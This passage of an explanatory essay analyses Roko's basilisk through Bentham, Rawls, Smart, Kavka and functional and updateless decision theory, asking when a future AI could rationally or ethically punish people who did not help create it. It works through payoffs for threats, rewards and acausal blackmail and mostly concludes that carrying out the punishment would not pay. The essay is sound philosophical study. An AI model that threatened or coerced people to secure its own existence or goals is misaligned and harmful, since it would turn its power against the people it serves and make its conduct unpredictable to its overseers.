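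Several of Bentham's other examples of inefficacious punishment would also exempt people from the basilisk's threat. He would spare people whom nobody had told about the law, as Roko's AI spares people who had never heard of existential risk. He would spare those who did not realise that the law covered what they were doing, such as a donor who gave half her income and believed that this was enough. He would also spare a person threatened with an equal or greater evil if she obeys, which would cover anyone more afraid of a rival AI that punishes contributors. Bentham excused small children because penalties as distant as the law's do not yet influence them. By that standard, many adults would also be exempt, because a punishment fifty years away, from a machine that nobody has built, would not influence them.

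Punishment is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents. Bentham divided the harm into four parts: the frustration of people who obey, the fear of people who have disobeyed and expect to suffer for it, the suffering itself, and the distress of everyone connected with them. The running example includes only the first (the 10 units that a contributor gives up) and the third (the 50 units that a non-contributor suffers). It also includes 10 units of resources. If a non-contributor also loses 5 units through years of dread, and her family and friends lose 15 when the AI punishes her, the total loss from each refusal is 80 units instead of 60.

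Bentham added that special circumstances can make a normally worthwhile punishment unprofitable. There may be too many offenders, one of them may have rare abilities that the community needs, or the public may think that the offender does not deserve the penalty. Roko's AI would probably face all of these. It demanded all of people's disposable income, so nearly everyone who knew of the danger would be an offender, including most of the researchers working on it. The public would probably also think that people do not deserve torture for giving too little to charity.

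Punishment is needless when something less harmful, such as instruction, would achieve the same end. People who want the AI built can explain its benefits or offer to pay for the work. Once the AI exists, neither is necessary.

At the end of the chapter, Bentham wrote that punishment can reform the offender, disable him, or set an example to others. He thought the example was the most important of these, in proportion to the number of people tempted to commit the same offence. A sentence for theft may influence a million potential thieves, but once an AI exists, nobody can still fail to help build it, so punishing someone for that offence would deter nobody from committing it. Bentham accepted that punishment may also satisfy those whom the offence injured, who in this case might include the families of people who died during the delay. But he thought that this satisfaction was never as great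 as the pain that produced it, and that nobody should impose a punishment only to provide that satisfaction.

### What the threat is worth in advance

A legislator normally decides on a penalty before anyone has broken the law, and so can count the offences it will prevent. Suppose somebody could choose the AI's policy at that stage, before the targets had made up their minds. If nobody would contribute without the threat, and it moves a share *s* of the people who know of it, the sum for the designers' clause applies again, with *s* in place of *q*. The result per person is

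120*s* − 60(1 − *s*) = 180*s* − 60,

which is positive only when *s* is more than one third.

The little available evidence suggests a much smaller share. In the 2016 survey of Less Wrong's community, 5.1 per cent of respondents called Roko's argument correct without qualification. If they had all contributed and nobody else had, the policy would have lost 51 units for each person who knew of it. About a fifth of respondents had felt anxious about the basilisk, if only briefly. If they had all contributed and nobody else had, the policy would still have lost about 23 units per person.

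After the fact, the size of *s* doesn't affect what the AI should do, because each punishment takes away 60 however many people have contributed.

The share of people the threat must persuade depends on how much welfare is lost with each refusal. If that loss is *L*, the policy is worthwhile when *s* is greater than *L*/(120 + *L*). Counting dread and grief raises *L* to 80 and the threshold from one third to 40 per cent. If the punishment lowers a person's welfare by 500 instead of 50, *L* is 510 even without dread and grief, and the threshold is 81 per cent.

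Harsher punishment may frighten more people into contributing. But suppose raising it from 50 to 500 doubles the share who contribute, from 40 to 80 per cent. Ignoring dread and grief again, the milder policy gains 12 units per person, while the harsher one loses 6, because the smaller number of people who refuse suffer so much more. If torture means a loss of a million units for each victim, one refusal among about 8,300 people is enough to make the policy a net loss. A utilitarian would therefore choose the mildest punishment that works. For a target who is certain that the AI will arrive and carry out its threat, a loss of 11 is enough to outweigh a contribution of 10, which makes the punishment closer to a fine than to the living hell Roko described.

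Threats can also provoke opposition. If one refuser in three is angry enough to work against the project and does it 180 units of damage, the AI loses an average of 120 units per refusal, and the threat must persuade half the people who hear of it to break even. The threat can do still more harm by offending people who were already willing to help. Suppose 20 people out of 100 would have contributed anyway. Without any backlash, the threat is worthwhile if it persuades at least 27 of the other 80. If it also drives away half of the willing 20, the AI loses a contribution worth 120 and carries out a punishment worth −60 for each of them, so the threat must persuade at least 37 of the other 80.

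Promising a reward would avoid most of these losses. A benevolent AI would give everyone any gift that did more good than the same resources could do elsewhere, so a reward reserved for contributors has to be slightly wasteful. For example, it might raise a contributor's welfare by 20 but use resources that could have done 30 units of good elsewhere. If the promise persuades a share *s* of the people who hear of it to contribute, the result is (120 − 10)*s*, or 110*s* per person. This is positive however few people respond, because the AI owes nothing to anybody who refuses. If a threat and a reward persuaded the same share, the threat would be better only when that share was above six sevenths, or about 86 per cent.

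People who would have contributed anyway also collect the reward, but in this example each reward uses up only 10 units. The AI would still be tempted to break its promise of a reward after the fact to save those 10 units per person, but the temptation to drop the threat is six times as great.

### Rawls on rules and the acts under them

A judge usually sends a thief to prison because she broke the law and the law sets the penalty, without asking whether imprisoning her will make the world happier. Rule utilitarians think a utilitarian can approve of this, because people should judge rules by the results of having them and then judge most acts by the rules. An act utilitarian instead judges each act by its own results. If punishing non-contributors were a good rule, a rule utilitarian AI might punish them even though each punishment scored −60.

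Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, gave the best-known defence of this division of labour. He imagined a boy asking his father why a man, J, is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put others in jail at all, his father says it protects everyone. A judge must reason in the first way, from what J did, while a legislator should reason in the second, from the future results of having prisons.

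Rawls thought that some rules create the acts they govern. For example, a person can swing a piece of wood anywhere, but can strike out only in baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has not understood the game, even if baseball would be better with four strikes. Rawls called an activity with rules of this kind a practice, and counted promising and punishment as practices. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to reconsider, so that other people can make plans. Someone whose only defense for breaking a promise is that it was best on the whole has likewise not understood what a promise is.

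The basilisk's punishment does not meet Rawls's conditions for the practice of punishment. He required that the law clearly specify both the offence and the penalty, that recognised authorities carry out the penalty after a proper trial, and that the statute be "on the books prior to the time of the offense". In 2060 the AI could set up a court and try people with great care, but it could not meet the last condition for things people did in 2010. It therefore could not use the practice to answer Bentham by saying that it was acting as a judge, and that the time to weigh harms and benefits was when somebody made the rule.

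These conditions are there for utilitarian reasons. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices, which gives people a motive to avoid some acts and prefer others. The system works only if people can find out the price before they buy. Rawls invented "telishment" to show what happens when a society drops one of the conditions. Under telishment, officials may frame an innocent man when making an example of him would help deter a wave of crime. People would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether officials might frame them next, and Rawls concluded that the institution would serve no useful purpose. People would feel similar alarm about a power that might punish them for failing to guess what it would later want from them, and obeying the law would not keep them safe.

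Rawls also thought it essential to a practice that people know its rules and can learn them. The rules don't have to be formally announced. People learn to wait their turn in a queue by seeing others do it and seeing what happens to those who push in. Roko's donors had never seen anyone punished for a small donation to AI research, though they had an argument from which they might work out the rule. Rawls remarked in a footnote that "Blue-prints for a practice do not make a practice," and people who have tried to work out the basilisk's rule have not agreed even on a blueprint. Roko's post alone mentions punishing both everyone who gave less than all their disposable income and the least generous half of donors, while later writers usually say the AI would punish anybody who has heard of it and does not help.

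An announcement by the AI's designers would come closer to what Rawls required than Roko's post did. The post might count as an announcement, since it described what the AI would punish, but Roko had no authority to speak for the AI, he was arguing that nobody should build it, and the post disappeared within hours.

Some rule utilitarians judge a rule by the results it would have if people generally accepted it, whether or not anyone accepts it now. One of them is Richard Brandt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* lists among the most prominent rule utilitarians. On such a view, the AI could ask whether people would have contributed if everyone had always accepted that future AIs punish those who do not. Perhaps they would have, but they would also have had to fear every future power that might want something from them, and a rule of rewarding contributors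 would probably have done better. Even if the punishing rule came out best, people did not accept it, so following it now would cause the suffering without producing the contributions.

### Smart's reply to the rule utilitarian

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the attempt to justify acts by rules was a mistake. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagined a rule that gives the best results 99 per cent of the time. He thought it sensible to follow the rule when there is no time to think, or when one's own interests might distort the calculation. But if someone has worked out the results, trusts the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule would do more good in this case, keeping it would be "superstitious rule-worship". Smart compared such a person to a sailor who calculates his exact position and then ignores it because his almanac, which is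 right 99 per cent of the time, gives a different one.

Smart's reasons for following rules apply far more to people than to a superintelligence. A man who sees a stranger drowning has no time to calculate the consequences of jumping in, and a man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate his children's. An AI deciding in 2060 whether to torture someone over a donation she didn't make in 2010 would have time to calculate. If it is as capable as Roko supposed, it would also need rules of thumb less than any person does.

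Rule utilitarians often reply that breaking a useful rule weakens it. Smart agreed that this usually matters a great deal, but described a case in which it does not. In his example, a man on a desert island promises his dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it will not make anyone trust promises less. Smart concluded that the man should give the money to the hospital, although Smart admitted that he would probably keep the promise himself.

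The AI has less reason to punish than the man in Smart's example has to keep his word. He made a promise and his friend died relying on it, whereas the AI made no threat and nobody relied on being punished. If the AI spares the non-contributors, people may well take the threat less seriously in future, but the AI will already have been built, so they can't delay it by withholding contributions.

Smart also separated whether an act was wrong from whether to condemn it. If someone in 1938 had rescued a drowning man who turned out to be Hitler, the rescue would have had terrible results, but it would still make sense to praise the rescuer, because praise encourages other people to be brave. Since praise and blame have results of their own, a utilitarian AI could judge that a woman did wrong in 2010 by keeping her money and still have to decide separately whether to punish her.

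Smart's argument does not persuade everyone, because many people feel that a promise is binding even when nobody would find out it was broken. Rawls could account for that feeling, since he held that making a promise means giving up the right to decide on the merits whether to keep it. But he also thought that a utilitarian practice should excuse people from following it when the consequences would be extremely severe. Torturing large numbers of people to no effect seems as clear a case for this exception as any.

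### Whether anyone could believe a utilitarian's threat

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that act utilitarians would be unable to make believable promises if everyone knew they were act utilitarians. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* sets out part of his reasoning. Keeping promises is valuable because people rely on them when they make plans, so it has this value only if people expect the promises to be kept. But a perfect act utilitarian keeps a promise only when that will have the best results, which depends on whether the other person expects him to keep it. The other person knows this, and can expect it only if the promiser already has a reason to keep the promise. The reasoning is circular, so the promise gives the promiser no reason to keep it and the other person no reason to expect that he will. Hodgson thought the same circularity would make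 it pointless for act utilitarians to tell one another the truth.

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972 in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly allowed his utilitarians to reason only from the facts stated in the example. Real utilitarians would also know other things. If they had grown up among people who usually told the truth, they would expect people to keep doing so, and that expectation would give each of them a reason to be truthful. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* sides with Hodgson and argues that a society of act utilitarians who all know that the others are act utilitarians cannot be consistently described.

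Even if Lewis was right about promises, his answer does not work for threats. Suppose people already expect an act utilitarian to do what he has announced. If he promised to meet a friend at the station, she will be waiting there, and he has a reason to go because letting her down would harm her. But if he threatened to punish her, her dread gives him a reason to call the punishment off. A benevolent AI would likewise do people good by sparing them the punishment they expect, so their expectation can't give it a reason to carry out the threat.

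### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The country must really intend to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would plainly be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race, and it would be too late to save the country. Yet it may be right to form the intention, since doing so will very probably mean that nobody is killed.

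Kavka thought that threats are an exception to most people's assumption that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, because an intention to retaliate can affect other people's minds even if the retaliation never happens. He also concluded that a rational and good leader could not form this intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It might therefore be right for the leader to corrupt himself, for example by undergoing re-education that made him care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

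Kavka specified four conditions for his paradoxes, and the AI clearly meets only the last. His argument therefore doesn't clearly defend the basilisk as a benevolent AI that has rightly made itself capable of cruelty.

1. The defender probably cannot prevent a very harmful and unjust offence without really intending to punish innocent people. The basilisk can bluff without even trying, because any fear of it arose before it existed. And keeping one's money is a much smaller offence than starting a nuclear war.

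2. The intention would very probably deter the offence. The AI can form its intention only after everyone has decided whether to contribute.

3. The punishment would do about as much harm as the offence, or less. A penalty of 50 for withholding a contribution worth 120 might satisfy this, but the endless torture of the popular versions would not.

4. The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

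The designers could come closer to meeting the second condition by building the intention into the AI while people were still deciding whether to contribute. Kavka thought that in such a case it could even be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform, because its threat would lose its force. But that reasoning holds only until the last contribution has come in.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka, arguing that if it was rational to adopt the intention, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails, even at a loss. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka and warned that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. On Kavka's view, a utilitarian can approve of the policy in advance and still condemn every punishment under it. Both figures are then correct, since 180*s* − 60 is the value of the policy in advance and the loss of 60 is the result of punishing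 after the fact.

Kavka also doubted that rule utilitarianism avoids the paradoxes. If its rules allow exceptions whenever the stakes are high enough, the paradoxes arise again in those cases. If they don't, its followers may have to obey a rule even when doing so causes a catastrophe.

### Whether Roko's AI would be utilitarian

Roko said that the punishment would be unjust in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky refused to call such an AI "friendly" or "utilitarian" because threats and torture are contrary to common human values. Elsewhere, in a remark that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it exist at "~0".

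Yudkowsky's reason is a good one for denying that the AI would be friendly, by which he meant that it would preserve human values, but it does not rule out a utilitarian AI. Utilitarians often reach conclusions that most people find repugnant. RationalWiki's article recounts that Yudkowsky himself had argued that it would be right to torture one person for fifty years if this kept specks of dust out of the eyes of enough people. Someone who accepts that cannot rule out the basilisk's punishment merely because it is torture.

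But in the dust-speck example the torture prevents the specks, and no utilitarian would defend it if it didn't. The basilisk tortures people after the delay is over, so the torture cannot shorten it. Roko was right that a utilitarian would not reject a useful punishment for being unjust, but he did not show that this punishment would be useful. It would not be useful to an AI that judges each act by what the act causes.

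An AI that believed in retribution could punish people even if the punishment did no good. Rawls described the retributive view as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing, whatever the consequences. On this view, the AI could punish people for what they had failed to do in 2010. But it would have trouble justifying Roko's choice of victims, because they were among the few people giving anything to reduce existential risk, while those who had ignored the problem were to enjoy a life of fun and plenty.

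## Decision theories that choose a policy rather than an act

The case against carrying out the threat relies largely on causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an act. Some philosophers and AI researchers reject that theory. On several of the alternatives, an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing, even if it never made the commitment and can no longer gain from the act. An AI that followed one of these theories might punish non-contributors even if neither it nor its designers had written punishment into its goal.

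### Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy

The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Before she arrived, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time guessed what she would do. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

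A causal decision theorist would take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what the predictor left in them. If the chance that box B is full is *q*, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 dollars, which is more for any value of *q*.

Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had done. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she could be 99 per cent sure of getting $1,000,000, so her expected winnings would be $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, her expected winnings would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. On this theory, she should therefore take only box B.

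People who take one box usually leave with a million, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that the reward does not make them rational.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy raises the same issue without a predictor. A woman and her exact psychological copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give her these winnings:

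| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her copy does. Her copy reasons identically, so they get $1,000 each. But if the two always choose alike, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating pays each of them a thousand times as much.

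Yudkowsky's first objection to the basilisk was that punishment after the fact gains nothing. In his 2014 comment, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, he wrote that most challenges to defection in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly challenges to that objection as well. Both the defector and the AI that spares everyone treat the other party's choice as fixed when making their own. Someone who thinks this is a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma has to ask whether the AI is making the same mistake.

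Evidential decision theory doesn't give the AI a reason to punish, although it recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself. By the time the AI acts, it knows that the target refused to contribute, and punishing her would be no evidence that she had contributed. Punishment would only lose the AI 60, so it spares her.

Evidential decision theory gives odd advice in other cases. Suppose a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone following the theory might give up smoking because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though quitting cannot prevent the cancer. Defenders of the theory have answers to this, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example confused, but cases like it led them to look for a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this case.

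### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's first proposal was timeless decision theory, which he was discussing on Less Wrong by 2009 and described at length in 2010. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were determining the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation is carried out. If a pocket calculator gives 391 for 17 × 23, a working calculator on another continent will give 391 too, though neither affects the other. In the same way, a woman who decides to cooperate can expect her copy to cooperate and a good predictor to have foreseen her decision.

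Wei Dai, a cryptographer, then developed updateless decision theory, in which the agent selects a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything the agent might observe, such as "spare her if she contributed, and punish her if she did not." The agent judges each policy by the probabilities it would have assigned before observing anything, and then does what the best policy prescribes for what it has observed.

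Functional decision theory is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for philosophers. Its rule is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> E[ *V* | do( FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) ].

- *P* is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to how things might be.
- *G* is a diagram of what depends on what. It includes ordinary causes, and also the way that a copy's choice or a predictor's forecast depends on the result of the agent's own reasoning.
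- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- *a* is one of the acts open to the agent, which considers each of them in turn.
- *V* is the value of the outcome, and E[…] is its expected value.
- The second FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), inside the brackets, is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for what the agent's decision procedure produces when the agent has observed *x*.
- "do(… = *a*)" means supposing that this variable had the value *a*, changing everything that depends on it according to *G*, and leaving the rest alone.
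- "argmax" picks the *a* that makes the expected value largest.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, so supposing that the procedure produces "take only box B" also changes the prediction. Taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one. The lesion, however, does not depend on anyone's decision procedure, so an agent who enjoys smoking goes on smoking.

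The corresponding rule for causal decision theory maximises E[ *V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x* ]. Unlike functional decision theory, it changes only the physical act and its effects, and it takes for granted that the agent has observed *x*. In functional decision theory, *x* only identifies which decision the agent is making, so the agent may conclude that it would probably not have observed *x* if it had decided otherwise.

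Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem illustrates a consequence of the second difference. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot make her pay later, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, a woman who follows causal or evidential decision theory has nothing to gain by paying. If she foresees this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. A woman who follows functional decision theory pays, because she reasons that if she were not going to pay, the driver would probably have left her in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents need no binding commitments, since they already act as they would have committed themselves to act. An AI that had "precommitted" in Roko's sense would act this way.

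Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a policy rather than a single act, as in updateless decision theory. They think this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents, and the basilisk is such a problem. They also admit that nobody has a general method for drawing *G*. People can often tell that a forecast depends on somebody's reasoning, but there is no procedure yet for inferring this from observation and experiment.

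### Alice, who knows Bob's program

The earlier example of Alice, who lives before the program Bob and knows his exact code, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Alice is in the predictor's position because she acts first, based on what she knows Bob will do. Bob acts later, like the woman choosing boxes.

Suppose Bob values the outcomes as the AI did in the game with one target: 120 for a contribution, 0 for sparing a refuser and −60 for punishing one. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will spare Alice once she has refused. She can see this in his code, so she refuses and he gets 0. If Bob is updateless, he compares policies. A policy of sparing her also gets him 0. If his policy is to punish refusal, Alice sees this in his code and contributes, so he gets 120 and never has to punish her.

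If Alice sometimes misreads the code, Bob may have to carry out the threat. If she misreads it and refuses one time in ten, the policy is still worth 102, the same as the designers' clause with a 90 per cent chance of success. When Bob finds that she has refused, he punishes her even though he has never bound himself to do so. He knows that this will leave him 60 worse off and cannot change her choice.

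An updateless AI might also wish that its creation had been more likely, which is the motive Roko gave it. If it judges policies as though its creation were still uncertain, a contribution that reduced the risk of extinction keeps its full value.

The example assumes that Alice gives in to a threat once she has verified it. Whether she should is a separate question.

### Paying after the coin has landed

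Some people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem are uneasy about an agent that pays when it already knows it has lost. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) isolates this issue in a thought experiment. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict decisions, tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it came up tails. He asks you for $100. He explains that if it had come up heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet him again.

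Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. The AI is in a similar position when it finds that a target has refused. The refusal corresponds to tails, the 60 units lost by punishing to the $100, and the contribution that a believed threat might have brought to the $10,000.

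Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory do not pay Omega, because they start from the fact that the coin came up tails. On the usual reading, an agent that follows the original version of timeless decision theory does not pay either, because it also treats the result of the toss as settled before comparing its options. Agents that follow updateless decision theory, or the version of functional decision theory that chooses a policy, do pay. Roko was drawing on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, but his argument works better with an updateless AI.

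Intuitions about the case depend on how one describes it. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such offers. Nesov pointed out that the popular forum slogan "Rationalists should win" could be taken as a reason to keep the $100.

A threat against many people is in one way easier to defend than paying Omega, because the contributions are real, whereas the $10,000 exists only in a history that did not happen. Suppose that 100 people know exactly what the AI's policy is, and that 50 of them would contribute if it punished refusers but none would if it spared them. An AI that punishes refusers gains 50 × 120 units from contributions and loses 50 × 60 by punishing, which leaves it with 3,000. An AI that spares them gets nothing.

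A commenter on Nesov's post imagined an opposite being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you are going to meet one or the other, and the chance that it is No-mega is *p*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about a third. Another commenter answered that once Omega has appeared, his existence is almost certain, while No-mega's is still a wild guess. This answer is less useful to an updateless agent, because it chose its policy using the probabilities from before either of them appeared. An updateless AI would similarly have to take into account the possible histories in which people foresaw its policy and stopped anyone from building it.

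### Objections to functional decision theory

Many academic philosophers think an agent should not pay in such cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines a man whom a blackmailer will ruin unless he makes a single payment of $1. According to functional decision theory, the man should refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant because the man is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

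*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) describes a higher-stakes case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person alive, so nobody will ever learn what you did. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that you should take the box with the bomb in it, because agents who take the left box almost always find it empty and save $100.

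MacAskill holds that when an agent is certain what each option will lead to, it should take the one with the best result. An AI that accepts this principle will spare the target. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who commented on a draft, replied that one should judge an agent by how it does across all the situations the set-up could produce. By that standard, taking the left box is the better policy, since it almost never results in a death. Another commenter noticed that the story does not specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulated boxes contained no bomb, a real bomb means the predictor made her rare mistake, and even an updateless agent would take the right box.

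Both critics also doubt that functional decision theory makes people better off. Schwarz points out that if two people are already facing the blackmailer, the one who follows causal decision theory does better, though counting how often each attracts blackmailers may favor the one who follows functional decision theory. He accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he suggests that the right test is how well an agent does in each decision it faces, however it came to face it.

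In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under the theory he should have the child, and he has a worse life than someone who follows causal decision theory. A commenter objected that if every ancestor had made the same choice for the same reason, the case would require an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that the father probably made the same choice.

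Schwarz also questions whether the theory is well defined. If an agent's procedure produces "take one box", then supposing that it produces "take both" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. It would follow that the box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a technical problem, and note that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproven claims that may turn out to be contradictory. Demski defended some of the vagueness as deliberate. He understood "functional decision theory" as a name for a family of theories, and thought updateless decision theory was the clearer member to argue about.

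Neither MacAskill nor Schwarz denies that it can be useful to be the kind of agent that carries out threats. MacAskill suggests that causal decision theory can assess characters as well as acts, so it may be right to become such an agent even if carrying out the threats is wrong. Schwarz would give the agent a desire for revenge, so that it wants to carry them out. Either suggestion would help the basilisk only if its designers gave it this disposition while people were still deciding whether to help build it.

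The theory reached an academic journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), and people were still arguing about it in 2026. Posts that link to MacAskill's critique include "Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems" (August 2025) and "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong" (June 2026). A July 2026 post proposed reframing Less Wrong's decision theories as "commitment theory".

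### Whether people's choices track the AI's policy

Even if the critics are wrong and the AI is right to choose policies, it still needs a reason to prefer punishing. Suppose half the targets contribute because they guess that the AI will punish refusers, and would have guessed the same whatever its real policy was. Punishing the others is then worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 60 = 30 units per target, while sparing them is worth 0.5 × 120 = 60. An updateless AI would spare them because its policy doesn't affect how many targets contribute, and this reason would hold whether or not the targets had already chosen.

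Follow-through is worthwhile only if people's choices track the AI's actual policy, meaning that fewer of them would contribute if it were really going to spare them. Let *s* be the share who contribute if the AI punishes refusers, and *u* the share who contribute if it spares them. Punishing is the better policy when

120*s* − 60(1 − *s*) > 120*u*, or equivalently *s* − *u* > (1 − *u*)/3.

Under the real policy, more than a third of the people who would otherwise refuse must contribute. If nobody would contribute to an AI that spares refusers, *s* must be above one third, as before, and if half would, *s* must be above two thirds.

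Punishing can be the better policy even if the targets' knowledge of the AI's policy is imperfect. Suppose each target works out the policy correctly with probability *k*, and contributes only if she concludes that the AI will punish. Then *s* is *k* and *u* is 1 − *k*, and punishing is the better policy when *k* is above 0.6.

But a cautious target may contribute even if she concludes that the AI would probably spare her. Suppose she is certain that the AI will arrive, initially thinks it equally likely to punish or spare her, and knows that her reasoning about which it will do is right 60 per cent of the time. If she concludes that it would spare her, she still puts the chance of punishment at 40 per cent, which is double the 20 per cent at which contributing 10 to avoid losing 50 becomes worthwhile. She contributes whatever she concludes, so the AI's policy doesn't affect her choice. Her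 reasoning could affect it only if it were right more than 80 per cent of the time, or more than 99.999 per cent if the punishment were a million units. The AI therefore has less reason to punish when people are readier to contribute on mere suspicion.

Yudkowsky's claim that no human knows enough to become the victim of such blackmail concerns how well the human can predict the AI. Even two agents who both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, he wrote in the comment on the Alignment Forum, must know certain things about each other before his theory recommends it. He thought that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might manage this. In Roko's argument, the human is the predictor and has to forecast a mind far more capable than her own, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem has extraordinary powers. A superintelligence could no doubt predict people well, but the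 argument depends on the human's prediction of the superintelligence.

Rough reasoning is sometimes enough to predict an exact result. For example, you can tell that 4,817 × 6,293 ends in 1 by multiplying only the last digits, 7 and 3. A target of the threat might likewise be able to predict the AI's decision without its code, if she could find the one consideration that determines what any AI that chooses the policy with the best outcome would do. But what such an AI should do depends on how many people's choices are based on accurate predictions of its policy, so she would also have to know how well everyone else had predicted it.

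Guessing from the AI's general type is easier, but it may not count as tracking. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor does better than chance without reproducing anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of functional decision theory, the player should treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. A target who thinks "AIs built by utilitarians are ruthless" predicts in the same way. She would make the same guess about an AI of that type even if it were going to spare her, so the AI has no reason to punish her.

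It may not be clear when a person's reasoning counts as the same as the AI's. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer whenever an ordinary calculator would leave it out. Whether the two are doing the same sums depends on what the minus sign means in that country, and he argues that the physical facts alone don't settle this. The problem would be far worse when comparing a human brain with a superintelligence.

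People who have thought about the basilisk have reached opposite conclusions from much the same arguments. If an AI arrives in 2060 and spares everyone, it may have considered the same argument that frightened readers of Roko's post in 2010. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his angry reply to Roko. He wrote that a distant AI could only have a motive to follow through on its blackmail if someone thought about that blackmail in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the detail required, and he was not sure that he knew it himself.

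## Refusing to respond to threats

Alice contributes because she knows from Bob's code that he would punish a refusal, and losing 10 is better than losing 50. But Bob chose that policy only because he expected her to give in. If she reliably ignored threats and he knew it, punishing refusal would get him −60 instead of 120, while sparing her would still get him 0. He would then have no reason to threaten her, and she would keep her 10.

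Yudkowsky proposed this policy in his 2010 reply to Roko. He described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". A positive acausal trade is an exchange that leaves both sides better off, even if no signal passes between them. He admitted that nobody could yet prove this equilibrium formally, and said that until then people should not think about distant blackmailers in detail. He added that any trades worth making could wait for a friendly AI, which could also cancel out a blackmailer's gains from people who gave in.

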